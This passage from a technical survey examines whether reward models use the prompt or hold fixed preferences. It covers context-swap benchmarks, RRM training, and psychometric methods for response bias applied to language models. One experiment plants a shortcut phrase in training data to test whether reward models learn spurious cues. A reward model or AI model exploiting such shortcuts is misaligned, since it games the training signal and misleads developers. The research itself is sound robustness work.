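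The result suggests that, on average, the original prompt contributed little to the size of the gap. This is consistent with Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's finding that responses nearly always score higher with their own prompt, because a wrong prompt can lower both scores by the same amount without changing the gap. But the model had trained on these datasets and may partly have memorised which response won. The average gap over random prompts can also stay the same while individual prompts widen or narrow it. Mao and colleagues warn of "catastrophic results" on new combinations of prompt and response, but the wrong preferences in their figure are an illustration rather than a measurement.

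### Similar instructions with different answers

An earlier test avoids much of this ambiguity by choosing the replacement carefully. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, introduced Contrast Instructions, which builds swaps from existing preference data. It pairs instructions that resemble each other but need different responses, such as "What does RAM stand for in computing?" and the same question about ROM. To find these pairs, they turned each instruction into a vector with a sentence-embedding model and kept pairs with a cosine similarity between 0.75 and 0.9. Pairs above that range might mean the same thing, and pairs below it would be too easy to tell apart.

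Each item contains two instructions, $I_A$ and $I_B$, and the response people preferred for each, $r_A$ and $r_B$. Both responses are good answers to something, so a general preference for well-written text is little help. The test makes two comparisons:

- *Response consistency* is the fraction of items where $r_A$ scores higher than $r_B$ under instruction $I_A$.
- *Instruction consistency* is the fraction where $r_A$ scores higher under $I_A$ than under $I_B$.

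Shen and colleagues trained reward models from LLaMA-7B, a 2023 language model, on four datasets covering technical questions, translation, summarisation and paraphrase. On average, the models scored 53.6% for response consistency and 49.4% for instruction consistency, where guessing would score 50%. Three of the researchers scored 82.8% and 81.7% by majority vote on 100 random items. The reward models scored 75.6% on the ordinary test sets from the same four datasets, so the usual evaluation did not reveal the problem.

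The earlier split of the score into $a(x)$, $b(y)$ and $c(x,y)$ shows that the two measures have complementary weaknesses. Response consistency compares two responses to one instruction, so $a$ cancels, but a fixed preference in $b$ can still decide the result. Instruction consistency compares two instructions for one response, so $b$ cancels but $a$ remains, and a reward model could fail because it scores every response higher under $I_B$. Shen and colleagues expected lower instruction consistency because training ranks responses but never instructions.

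Combining all four scores removes both problems:

$$\big[r(I_A,r_A) - r(I_A,r_B)\big] - \big[r(I_B,r_A) - r(I_B,r_B)\big].$$

This equals $2v$ and contains only the $c$ terms, so a positive value means that the reward model adjusts in the right direction.

### Prompts written to fit each response

RAM and ROM differ in their facts, but many real differences between users are about style, where the less suitable response isn't false. *RMGAP*, the benchmark with the two definitions of armed robbery, tests this case by working backwards from the responses.

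Its designers started with 3,371 prompts from public datasets. For each prompt, language models wrote four responses that differ in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. Each response was assigned one of five levels on each dimension, and the assigned levels of any two responses differ by at least eight in total. Another model then received all four responses and wrote a realistic request for each, designed to make that response the only suitable one without naming the style outright. With two paraphrases of each request, there are 12 prompts for each set of four responses.

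Two language models graded the responses and prompts, and a third settled disagreements. Automatic checks removed wrong mathematical answers, failing code and refusals. The designers also inspected a random 20% of the data by hand. The final dataset contains 1,097 sets of four responses.

Each response is the right choice for one request in four, so a reward model that always ranks the four in the same order picks the best response exactly 25% of the time. It also gets exactly 50% of the pairwise comparisons right. These baselines are the same whether the fixed order comes from length, formatting or anything else.

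The benchmark includes 24 reward models and judging methods. Some are conventional reward models that output a score. Others are general language models that grade each response separately ("pointwise"), rank all four together ("listwise"), or estimate the probability that a response is good ("verifier"). The consistency column gives the percentage of cases in which all three wordings of a request produce the same ranking of the four responses. The first two rows are calculated baselines.

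| Reward model | Pairwise accuracy | Best of four | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed order | 50.0 | 25.0 | 100.0 |
| Random order each time | 50.0 | 25.0 | 0.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 69.97 | 49.16 | 57.95 |
| Qwen3-235B, listwise | 69.77 | 49.27 | 16.34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, verifier | 66.81 | 43.82 | 34.58 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, pointwise | 52.51 | 29.15 | 42.26 |

The best result for choosing among four responses is 49.27%, almost twice what a fixed order would get but still wrong more than half the time. For the Skywork model, a pairwise accuracy of 69.97% means the reversal rate is between 40% and 70%. *RMGAP* doesn't report the exact rate, although it could be calculated from the same scores.

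Two models trained with direct preference optimization got only 54% and 55% of the pairwise comparisons right, yet their rankings were the same across all three wordings of a request 56% and 59% of the time. Random rankings would almost never be this consistent, so the low scores probably reflect strong preferences that the request seldom overrides. The models could also be consistently misreading the requests. Distinguishing these explanations would require knowing how often each model's ranking stays the same across the four different requests.

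Scores below 25% need a different explanation. When Llama-3.1-8B graded each response separately, it picked the right one only 9.59% of the time. Frequent ties are the likely cause, because the model gives whole-number grades from 1 to 10 and the benchmark counts a tie as an error.

### Stated criteria

A user can also say outright what the judge should value. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024) describes a dataset of more than 20,000 paired items, each with a context that determines which of two responses to a prompt is better. Every context has an alternative that reverses the preference, so a judge that ignores the context will be right only half the time. The dataset differs by design from an earlier one, in which adding the context usually didn't change the preference.

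Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Omni-Reward*, extended stated criteria to images, video, audio and 3D objects. Their benchmark has 3,725 pairs, each with a human-written criterion, such as whether a video description gives the events in order. To test criteria that oppose a model's default preference, they first asked each model to choose without any criterion. They then divided the pairs into an *invariant* group, where that choice matched the correct answer under the criterion, and a *shifted* group, where it didn't. With the criterion supplied, two general-purpose models from 2024 acting as judges were less accurate on the shifted group than on the invariant one, GPT-4o-mini by 26.32% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 18.50%.

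These drops are fairly small. By definition, a model that ignored the criterion and repeated its default choice would get 100% on the invariant group and 0% on the shifted group. The two judges must therefore have used the criteria on many of the shifted pairs, though their defaults still led to some wrong answers.

The remaining drop still overstates that pull because some of the shifted pairs, like some in Li and colleagues' shortcut-fail subset, will be difficult or mislabelled regardless of the criterion. Giving each pair two opposing criteria avoids this problem, since both groups then contain the same responses.

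### Leaked cues, disputed reversals and weak comprehension

A machine-written prompt may share wording or tone with the response it is supposed to favour. In *RMGAP*, the model that wrote the prompts was given the responses, so a formal prompt tends to go with a formal response. A reward model could then pick the preferred response by matching tone, without taking the user's needs into account.

The results for EndoRM, one of the scoring methods in *RMGAP*, suggest how well such matching can work. EndoRM has no preference training. It scores a response by the probability an ordinary language model assigns to its words after the prompt, and it discounts later words so steeply that the first 30 tokens carry 89% of the weight. With Qwen2.5-7B, it picked the right response of four 37.16% of the time and got 61.30% of the pairwise comparisons right. It did better than both models trained with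 direct preference optimization, though its scores mostly reflect how naturally the opening words follow the request.

Paraphrasing the requests doesn't remove the leak, because a paraphrase usually keeps the tone. The request for a legal definition of armed robbery includes the words "precise, objective", and one of its paraphrases has "exact, neutral". Reporting the score of a simple program that matches words or tone would help. Existing instructions, as in Contrast Instructions, are safer because nobody wrote them to fit a rival pair of responses. The label swaps in *Using Context Is Not Enough* are safer still, since they change no response text. Leaked cues make a test easier, so they can explain why a reward model passes but not why it fails.

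A model may instead fail because people wouldn't agree that the preference should reverse. For example, a teenager might well prefer the terse definition. The best way to check is to have people take the test, as Shen and colleagues did. People scored 82.8%, so a reward model scoring 80% would be close to human performance. Jin and colleagues had three annotators label each pair and discarded the 15% of pairs they couldn't agree on. Agreement was 0.701 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. *RMGAP* reports no human score, so we can't tell how far above 49.27% a careful person would score.

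Finally, a reward model may use the prompt but misinterpret it. For example, it has to infer that a "community safety workshop" calls for chatty prose. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* addresses this by using GPT-4 Turbo to write easy items that people would agree on, accepting that the right choice would be rather obvious to anyone who considered the context. Failing an easy item is better evidence that the model ignored the context.

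Weak comprehension probably accounts for a good part of the smaller models' errors in *RMGAP*. With the scoring method held constant, going from Qwen3-8B to Qwen3-235B raised pairwise accuracy from 57.84% to 69.77% for listwise ranking and from 44.95% to 58.08% for pointwise grading. *RMGAP* concludes that limited capacity isn't the only cause of failure, because the best 235-billion-parameter result is only about three points above that of a 7-billion-parameter verifier, but those two results come from different scoring methods.

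### Training on responses from other prompts

If ordinary preference data rarely punishes a context-independent preference, a developer can add data that does. Liu and colleagues do this in RRM, short for robust reward model, without collecting any new labels:

1. Shuffle the dataset twice, so that each prompt receives the two responses from each of two other prompts. It now has two responses of its own and four outsiders.
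2. Pair each of its own responses with each outsider, and label its own response the winner. This gives eight comparisons.
3. Pair the outsiders with one another, and label each pair a tie. This gives six more.

Step 2 assumes that even a rejected response is an acceptable answer to its own prompt, which is usually true because a language model wrote it for that prompt.

For a reward model that outputs scores, it is easy to see why step 2 works. Each response wins four comparisons under its own prompt and loses four under the two prompts it visits. Suppose a scorer $b(y)$ uses only the response. When we add up $b(\text{winner}) - b(\text{loser})$ over all these comparisons, every response's score appears four times with a plus sign and four times with a minus sign, so the average gap is zero. Because $-\log\sigma$ is a convex function, the average loss can't be lower than the loss at the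 average gap:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\sigma(\text{gap})\big] \;\ge\; -\log\sigma\big(\mathbb{E}[\text{gap}]\big) = \log 2.$$

So on these comparisons no response-only scorer can beat a coin toss, not even one that has memorised every response.

Step 3 includes the random-prompt swap that Mao and colleagues later used as a test. Two of the six ties involve the chosen and rejected responses from one other prompt, and training pushes the gap between those responses toward zero.

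Most of the new comparisons are easy, so Liu and colleagues ran an ordinary reward model on a random half of them and kept those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. This enlarged the training set from about 700,000 comparisons to 2.4 million. By a rough calculation, the model was off by that much on about a third of the new comparisons it saw. After the filtering, wins and losses are no longer exactly balanced.

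RRM raised average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, from 80.61% to 84.15%. Liu and colleagues then used each reward model to train a generator with direct preference optimization. Using RRM raised the generator's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval-2 from 33.46% to 52.49% and reduced its average response length from 2,416 characters to 1,723.

They also planted a shortcut by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the chosen responses in the training data. They then added the phrase to a generator's responses at random, so it was unrelated to quality. The ordinary reward model was more likely than RRM to select responses with the phrase.

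Much of the gain on AlpacaEval-2 may come from reducing the preference for length. ODIN, a method that separates only length from the rest of the reward, reached 48.29% in the same comparison. Ties contributed little, since the win rate was still 51.73% without them.

Two other groups have since retrained RRM as a baseline. The table gives the change in RewardBench accuracy, in percentage points, compared with an ordinary reward model trained by the same group.

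| Test | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, Gemma-2 9B | −1.3 | +14.0 | +5.4 | −4.0 | +3.5 |
| Mao and colleagues, Llama-3 8B | +2 | +6 | +8 | +4 | +5 |
| Mao and colleagues, Mistral 7B | +4 | +3 | +5 | +1 | +4 |
| Lu and colleagues, Gemma-2 9B | +0.8 | +4.6 | −8.8 | +8.5 | +1.3 |
| Lu and colleagues, Gemma-2 2B | −1.4 | +2.4 | −14.3 | +13.3 | 0.0 |

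Only Chat Hard improved every time. Safety and Reasoning moved in opposite directions in Liu's and Lu's experiments, even with the same 9-billion-parameter base model. Lu and colleagues used only 70,000 comparisons and had to handle ties differently, by penalising the squared reward gap, so their experiment isn't an exact replication.

The losses on Safety may occur because a polite refusal written for one harmful request often suits another just as well, but RRM labels it the loser whenever it is paired with a different prompt. Lu and colleagues noticed a related problem with their own method. It rewards responses for matching the prompt's intention, and a refusal can look off-topic next to a harmful answer that does what the user asked.

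A more basic limitation of RRM is that its new comparisons train the reward model to prefer a relevant response to an irrelevant one, but never reverse the order of two relevant responses. The irrelevant responses are also chosen at random, so they are usually far off topic. When Lu and colleagues made longer versions of good responses, some of which drifted slightly from the question, an ordinary 9-billion-parameter reward model preferred the on-topic version only 50.0% of the time. RewardBench doesn't test reversals, so the gains in the table are only indirect evidence that RRM makes better use of the context.

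Other training data comes closer to the designed tests. Jin and colleagues took existing pairs of responses and had GPT-4o write a criterion favouring one response or the other. Three other models checked the results, leaving 69,000 new comparisons. They trained one reward model on these plus 248,000 ordinary comparisons, and another on the ordinary ones alone. On the text-only part of their benchmark, which tests how well a model follows a stated criterion, the original language model scored 61.39%. Training on ordinary comparisons alone lowered the score to 54.92%, while training on both sets raised it to 75.30%.

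Shen and colleagues trained a reward model on examples in the Contrast Instructions format and used it to train a generator. On 500 technical questions, raters preferred this generator's answer 42.2% of the time, preferred the answer of a generator trained on the standard reward model 31.1% of the time, and were unsure about the rest. They rated the new generator's answers more useful (57.8% against 50.9%) but no more relevant (92.2% against 92.4%). Both generators already stayed on topic, so the new one improved by better answering the particular question.

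Training on reversed labels can also make a reward model worse. Mao and colleagues took preference data from the discussion site Reddit and added copies of some items with an extra instruction to be as long, or as short, as possible. They chose the instruction so that the originally rejected response became the right one, which can be checked by counting words. A one-billion-parameter reward model trained on the mixture scored 46.4% on RewardBench, compared with 52.0% for one trained on the original items alone. The model trained on the mixture strongly preferred the originally rejected responses even without the instruction. The length rule was much easier to learn than the original preferences, and the model applied what it learned from the new items to the original ones too.

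## Questionnaire methods for detecting answers that ignore the content

Psychologists faced a similar problem long before reward models. Some people agree with almost any statement on a questionnaire, which is called *acquiescence*. If every item on an anxiety scale is worded like "I worry about things", such a person scores as high as someone who is anxious, and you can't tell the two apart from their answers.

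In 1950, the American psychologist Lee Cronbach described habits of this kind as *response sets*. They are now more often called *response bias*, a tendency to answer in one direction whatever the item says. The usual remedy is to mix in *reverse-keyed* items, where agreement indicates less of the trait. "I keep my cool" is a reverse-keyed item for anxiety. An anxious person agrees with a statement about worrying and disagrees with the one about keeping cool, while an acquiescent person agrees with both. A context swap uses the same idea, since it reverses the correct preference while a model that judges only the response keeps the same one.

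Acquiescence is one way to ignore the content. People also tick the same box for every item, click at random, or read carefully at first and then stop. Psychologists call this *careless responding* and have developed several indices to detect it from the answers alone.

### Indices of careless responding

Four of the best-known indices work as follows:

- *Longstring* is the length of the longest run of identical answers. It detects people who tick one box repeatedly and misses people who click at random.
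- *Even-odd consistency* splits each scale into its even-numbered and odd-numbered items, scores the two halves, and correlates the half-scores across scales for one person. Random clicking gives a correlation near zero. A person who is consistent for the wrong reason can still do well.
- *Psychometric synonyms and antonyms* are pairs of items whose answers correlate strongly among careful people, positively for synonyms and negatively for antonyms. The index is the correlation across such pairs within one person. Random clicking moves it toward zero. For someone who gives the same answer every time, there is no variation from which to compute it.
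- *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far a person's whole set of answers lies from the sample average, taking into account how the items normally vary together. It flags unusual combinations of answers, but it can miss a person who always picks the middle option, since the middle is often close to the average.

To find out how well these methods work, Goldammer, Stöckli and colleagues (2024), in *Careless responding detection revisited*, had Swiss conscripts watch a five-minute video of a candidate for non-commissioned officer and rate his personality on 60 items. One group answered carefully, one was careless on the last third of the items, and one was careless throughout. The careless groups were told to finish quickly without getting caught. In the first experiment (357 people), half the items were reverse-keyed. In the second (341 people), all the items for a given trait were keyed in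 the same direction.

The table gives the area under the curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen careless person gets a more suspicious score on the index than a randomly chosen careful one. Guessing gives 0.5, and "chance" marks results that Goldammer and colleagues couldn't distinguish from guessing. The last row covers three absurd statements, such as "I have never brushed my teeth", which the researchers hid among the real items.

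| Index | Last third careless, mixed keying | Last third careless, one-way keying | All careless, mixed keying | All careless, one-way keying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-odd consistency | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Synonyms | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Antonyms | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Longstring | chance | chance | 0.64 | chance |
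| Response time | 0.68 | chance | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Absurd statements | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.83 |

Even-odd consistency did well in every condition, and longstring was close to useless. Combining all the indices that did better than chance worked better than using any single index. In the first experiment, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of careful people, the combination detected 73% of those who were careless throughout, compared with 47% for the absurd statements.

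Longstring probably performs better than it appears to here, because anyone trying not to get caught will avoid ticking the same box sixty times. In *More than just noise*, Ertuna, Kaya-Uyanik and Gençaslan (2026) studied people who weren't acting. They gave 1,112 Turkish students a 36-item scale and an item that told them to choose "Neutral". The 126 students (11.3%) who chose something else were classed as careless, and both longstring and even-odd consistency supported this classification. All six reverse-keyed items were among the ten items whose statistics changed most when Ertuna and colleagues removed the careless students.

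Mahalanobis distance, on the other hand, performed better than its reputation suggests. *Detecting Careless Responding in Survey Data Using Stochastic Gradient Boosting* (2021) lists it as effective only for truly random answers. The conscripts' answers may have been close enough to random for the method to work.

Careless respondents who repeat one answer are hard to detect when all the items point the same way, because an attentive person with a firm opinion also gives nearly the same answer to every item, however many there are. Uglanova, Nagy and Ulitzsch (2026) showed this by simulation in *Understanding when mixture models effectively identify careless responding*. They generated 500 respondents, 10% of them careless, and fitted a statistical model that sorts people into an attentive group and a careless one. When the careless respondents repeated one answer and all the items pointed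 the same way, the model's estimate of the careless share fell as low as 6%, and adding more items made the underestimate worse. Wording some items in the opposite direction generally made careless respondents easier to identify.

A reward model with a context-independent preference resembles these hard cases much more than it resembles a random clicker. If it always prefers the longer response, it does so on both even- and odd-numbered pairs. It also doesn't produce long strings of identical answers, as long as the longer response is sometimes listed first and sometimes second. Its distance from the average reward model is small if the other models also prefer longer responses. It would be detected only by items where the right answer reverses.

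### Splitting answers into trait and bias

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, used reverse-keyed items to measure how much of a language model's answers comes from bias. They write respondent $i$'s answer to item $j$ as

$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}.$$

Here $m$ is the midpoint of the answer scale, which is 3 on a scale from 1 to 5. The respondent's trait is $\theta_i$, on the same scale. The key $k_j$ is $+1$ for a forward item and $-1$ for a reverse-keyed one, so it determines which way the trait moves the answer. The bias $b_i$ isn't multiplied by the key, so it moves every answer the same way. The last term, $\varepsilon_{ij}$, is noise.

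Averaging over many items removes most of the noise. The respondent's average answers to the forward and reverse-keyed items are then approximately

$$F_i = \theta_i + b_i, \qquad R_i = 2m - \theta_i + b_i.$$

Subtracting $R_i$ from $F_i$ cancels the bias, and adding them cancels the trait. Solving each result gives the two estimates:

$$\hat\theta_i = m + \frac{F_i - R_i}{2}, \qquad \hat b_i = \frac{F_i + R_i}{2} - m.$$

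So half the difference gives the trait's distance from the midpoint, and half the sum, minus the midpoint, gives the bias. If the midpoint is 3, a respondent who averages 4.5 on forward items and 2.5 on reverse-keyed ones has a trait score of 4 and a bias of 0.5. A language model that answers 4 to everything has a trait score of 3 and a bias of 1.

A language model that answers 3 to everything also has a trait of 3, but its bias is 0, the same as for an attentive respondent with an average personality. The method therefore can't detect a habit of choosing the midpoint. Meyer and colleagues mention that a richer model could include midpoint tendencies.

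With many respondents, one can also ask whether they differ from each other mainly in trait or mainly in bias. Let $\sigma_\theta^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$ be the variances of the two across respondents. Then

$$\text{Cov}(F, R) = \text{Cov}(\theta + b,\; -\theta + b) = \sigma_b^2 - \sigma_\theta^2.$$

The two cross terms, $\text{Cov}(\theta,b)$ and $-\text{Cov}(b,\theta)$, cancel. If respondents differ mostly in trait, those with high forward averages have low reverse averages, and the covariance is negative. If they differ mostly in bias, the two averages rise and fall together, and the covariance is positive.

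When trait and bias are independent and noise is negligible, $F$ and $R$ have the same variance, $\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_b^2$. Dividing by it gives the correlation $\rho$, and rearranging gives the share of the variation that comes from bias:

$$\pi_b = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_b^2} = \frac{1 + \rho}{2}.$$

### Language models compared with people

Meyer and colleagues applied this to a 300-item questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits, in which 40% to 60% of the items for each trait are reverse-keyed. They already had the answers of 20,993 people. They put the same items to 56 language models, each item in a fresh conversation, and treated each model as one respondent. Ten models were proprietary and the other 46 had open weights and between one and 70 billion parameters. These are the correlations between forward and reverse averages:

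| Trait | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.73 | +0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.74 | +0.64 |
| Extraversion | −0.75 | +0.81 |
| Agreeableness | −0.69 | +0.61 |
| Neuroticism | −0.82 | +0.68 |

Bias accounts for 9% to 16% of the differences between people and 81% to 90% of the differences between language models. Five of the models gave the same number for all 300 items. Leaving out those five models lowers the correlations only to between +0.55 and +0.74.

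Misread negations could produce the same pattern, since many reverse-keyed items contain a "not". When the researchers kept only the reverse-keyed items without negation, the correlations changed by less than 0.1.

These percentages describe differences between models, not the answers of any one model. If training made every language model equally agreeable, $\sigma_\theta^2$ would be close to zero and even slight biases would account for nearly all the variation. That doesn't seem to have happened, since the models' trait estimates lay near the midpoint on all five traits, but we couldn't tell from the percentage alone. The percentage can also understate bias, because a bias that all the models share adds nothing to $\sigma_b^2$. It could be zero even if every model said yes to everything. The individual estimates $\hat b_i$ don't have this problem.

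Among the open models, the size of the bias correlated only weakly with the logarithm of the parameter count (between −0.14 and −0.25), and the correlation wasn't statistically significant for any trait. The proprietary models, which the researchers queried in April and May 2026, were less biased. Their typical bias matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness and was about twice the median person's on openness and extraversion.

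Meyer and colleagues conclude that even the most capable models remain "outside the human range", which is hard to reconcile with the matches on two of the five traits. The conclusion fits better with their comparison of the models to the average human, whose bias is very small because yea-saying and nay-saying cancel out across people. But this comparison averages away individual biases for people and not for models. The researchers prefer it because it also removes noise from the human answers.

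### Why high internal consistency is no defence

A researcher who suspects that a questionnaire score is meaningless will usually check whether its items agree with one another. The standard measure is Cronbach's alpha, which Cronbach published in 1951, a year after his paper on response sets. For $n$ items with an average correlation of $\bar r$ between them, it is

$$\alpha = \frac{n\bar r}{1 + (n-1)\bar r}.$$

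Values above about 0.8 usually pass as good. However, a response bias also makes items agree, and we can calculate by how much. Before computing alpha, researchers flip the answers to reverse-keyed items so that a high number always means more of the trait. In the model above, a forward answer is then $\theta + b$ plus noise, and a flipped reverse answer is $\theta - b$ plus noise. Two items with the same key have a covariance of $\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_b^2$, and two with opposite keys have a covariance of $\sigma_\theta^2 - \sigma_b^2$. If a fraction $p$ of the items are reverse-keyed and the scale is fairly long, the average is about

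$$\sigma_\theta^2 + (1 - 2p)^2\,\sigma_b^2.$$

When no items are reverse-keyed, bias contributes as much to consistency as the trait does. For example, if each of 56 language models answered every item with its own fixed number, alpha would be 1, its maximum. Reverse-keying half the items removes the contribution of bias.

Meyer and colleagues found almost exactly this. Their 29 scales and tasks (the five personality scales and 24 measures of attitudes to risk) ranged from having no reverse-keyed items to having half. The correlation between the proportion of reverse-keyed items and the average agreement between items was −0.95 for language models and −0.41 for people. On scales with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' alphas were between 0.85 and 0.96, which would look excellent in a published study. On balanced scales, agreement between items fell to about zero, and alpha was as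 low as −0.52 on one task. A short balanced scale with almost no trait variation should produce a negative alpha, because slightly more than half of its item pairs have opposite keys.

The same caution applies to reward models. One that always ranks responses by length is perfectly consistent across different wordings of a request.

### Do language models lean toward yes or no?

Meyer and colleagues found that some language models were biased toward agreement and others toward disagreement. If the models had learned acquiescence from human text, they should mostly have said yes.

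Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, reported a bias toward answering "no". He gave five models nine classification tasks on legal texts, seven in English, one in German and one in Polish. Each question had a neutral form with two options, such as "valid" or "void", and other forms that asked whether the clause is valid, whether the model agrees that it is valid, or whether it disagrees that it is valid. In English, all five models answered "no" to the plain yes/no question 31% to 203% more often than they chose the second option in the neutral form. When asked whether they disagreed, four of the five also answered "no" more often than they had chosen the second option, although "no" then means that the clause is valid. He found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

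The comparison for the "disagree" question is misleading, though. Someone who chose "valid" in the neutral form should answer "no" when asked whether they disagree, so the number of "no" answers should be compared with the number of *first* options chosen in the neutral form. By that comparison, "no" became less common in all five models.

The "agree" and "disagree" questions are a reverse-keyed pair. A consistent model answers yes to exactly one of them, so its yes rate across the two must average 50%. Braun's English counts give the following percentages.

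| Model | Yes to "agree" | Yes to "disagree" | Average | Bias toward yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.1 | 59.0 | 63.1 | +13.1 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 41.7 | 78.4 | 60.0 | +10.0 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 75.3 | 52.7 | 64.0 | +14.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 38.0 | 92.1 | 65.0 | +15.0 |
| GPT-4o | 41.8 | 56.5 | 49.1 | −0.9 |

By this measure, four of the models lean toward yes and GPT-4o doesn't lean either way. In Polish, all five lean toward yes. Braun's English result may instead reflect a preference for whichever option comes first in the neutral form. Llama-3.1-8B chose the first option 86% of the time in that form, and any other wording would remove the first option's advantage. The half-sum is also imperfect here, because a model that has trouble with the word "disagree" could also average above 50%.

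A larger comparison supports the view that the direction of the bias depends on the model. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) gave 29 models yes/no questions about what follows from sentences containing words such as "probably" and "might". They define bias as accuracy on questions where yes is correct minus accuracy on questions where no is correct. If every answer is either yes or no, this is twice the half-sum estimate. The bias ranged from +0.84 for Qwen3-0.6B, which said yes to nearly everything, to −0.66 for a small Gemma 4 model. Only nine models scored above 50% on both kinds of question.

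Hasan and colleagues negated half of their questions, which affects what their bias measure means. Claude Opus 4.7 has a bias of −0.25, but this apparent tendency to answer "no" comes entirely from the negated questions. On those, it got 25% right where the correct answer was yes and 76% where it was no. On the questions without negation, the figures were 89% and 87%, so it had almost no bias.

Some of those questions are ambiguous even to people, because "Is it not correct that...?" can be a request for agreement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered yes to 24% of questions with words such as "incorrect" and to 85% of equivalent questions with "not correct". The safest reverse-keyed items therefore change the subject matter, as "I keep my cool" does, without changing the grammar.

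### The same arithmetic on reward gaps

The half-sum and half-difference also work on a reward model's scores. The answer is then the reward for B minus the reward for A, so the midpoint is 0. The two contexts act as the two items, keyed $+1$ where B should win and $-1$ where A should.

The two estimates are, apart from a change of sign, the $u$ and $v$ that determine whether a context swap reverses the preference. In the invented example of the child and the specialist, the gaps of 1.0 and 2.0 give a response bias of $(2.0 + 1.0)/2 = 1.5$ and a context part of $(2.0 - 1.0)/2 = 0.5$. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the child's gap of 1.0 gives B a probability of $\sigma(1.0) = 0.73$ of being preferred, although A is right for the child.

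When averaging over many pairs, it helps to assign the label B by some feature, such as always giving it to the longer response. The average half-sum then estimates how many points the reward model adds for length and anything correlated with length in those pairs. If B is whichever response the dataset lists second, positive and negative biases can cancel in the average.

The covariance doesn't carry over as well. Suppose the context part is 2 for every pair and the response bias varies between −0.5 and 0.5. The reward model then reverses its preference correctly every time. But the context part has no variance, so the two gaps are perfectly correlated across pairs, which in a questionnaire would indicate pure bias. Multiplying the two gaps of each pair avoids this:

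$$(u + v)(u - v) = u^2 - v^2.$$

The product is negative exactly when the preference changes, regardless of the other pairs. The sign of $v$ then shows whether the preference changed in the right direction.

All this is an analogy, because Meyer and colleagues studied answers to questionnaires, not reward gaps. The closest experiment on reward models is in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025). They don't use the psychometric model but do something very similar. They used ten open reward models to score every token in each model's vocabulary (words, word fragments, bits of code) as an answer to two opposite questions: what, in one word, is the best thing ever, and what is the worst?

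Many tokens scored badly on both questions, and a few, including "depends" and "impossible", scored well on both. If the scores depended only on how well a token fits the question, one might expect the best answers to one question to be the worst answers to the other. Christian and colleagues list tokens by the sum and the difference of their two scores, which are twice the half-sum and half-difference. In most of the models, more common words also tended to score higher under both questions. This looks like a genuine response bias, since being common doesn't make a word a better answer to either question.

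### Where the analogy fails

A personality questionnaire has around thirty items in each direction for every trait, so differences in how strongly they are worded tend to average out. A context swap has only one prompt in each direction, and the two may not be equally strong. Suppose a reward model has no response bias, but the specialist's prompt moves the gap by 3 toward B and the child's prompt moves it by 1 toward A. The gaps are 3 and −1, so the reward model is right both times, but the half-sum gives a response bias of 1.

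A similar objection applies to the original example. The gaps of 2.0 and 1.0 could come from a fixed preference of 1.5, or from a reward model that has no fixed preference but misreads the child's question as a request for technical detail, and we can't tell which from two numbers alone.

More prompts can help, and the benchmark *RMGAP* has the right structure to supply them. For any two of the four responses in a set, it includes requests that favour each one, in three wordings. Its 1,097 sets give 6,582 reverse-keyed pairs. Averaging over the wordings would reduce the effect of odd phrasing. Averaging over many pairs would reduce the effect of differences in how strongly the requests favour their responses, unless requests for one style are systematically more forceful than requests for another. Human ratings of each request's strength would help to check that.

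A reward model also has no equivalent of the trait $\theta$ in a questionnaire, which is a stable fact about a person and has no correct value. The context part of a reward gap has a correct direction that changes from pair to pair, so it is closer to a test score than to a personality trait. Hasan and colleagues use questions with right answers, so their work is in some ways a better guide than a personality inventory. Their main measure is the lower of the two accuracies, which is 0 for a model that always gives the same answer. For reward pairs, the equivalent would be the lower of the accuracy on pairs where the longer response should win and the accuracy on pairs where the shorter one should.

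The most serious difference is that preferring one response in every context is often correct, whereas agreeing with every statement on a questionnaire is always a bias. A response with an invented drug dosage should lose to an accurate one whether a child or a pharmacist is asking. A fragment of computer code is a poor answer to both of Christian's questions, so its low total is not a flaw in the reward model. The half-sum combines such legitimate judgments with preferences for length or jargon and cannot separate them.

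## Separating the part of a reward that depends only on the response

The half-sum estimates a fixed preference from just two prompts. Mao and colleagues estimate it from many. They split the reward gap between two responses into two parts:

$$\Delta(x) = \delta + \gamma(x).$$

The *prompt-free gap* $\delta$ is the same under every prompt, and the *prompt-related gap* $\gamma(x)$ is the rest of the reward gap. They correspond to the differences in $b$ and $c$ in the earlier three-term split. In a conference poster, Mao and colleagues describe $\delta$ as which response the reward model would prefer if the prompt were unknown, and $\gamma$ as the preference information that the prompt adds.

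Any number could serve as $\delta$, since $\gamma$ would absorb the difference, so the split needs a rule for choosing it.

### Two conditions on the information in each part

The rule comes from *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero if the two are independent. To apply it, Mao and colleagues turn gaps into random choices between the two responses, using the Bradley-Terry probability $\sigma(\text{gap})$. There are four such choices:

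- The *full* choice uses $\Delta(x)$.
- The *averaged* choice uses the full choice's probability, averaged over prompts.
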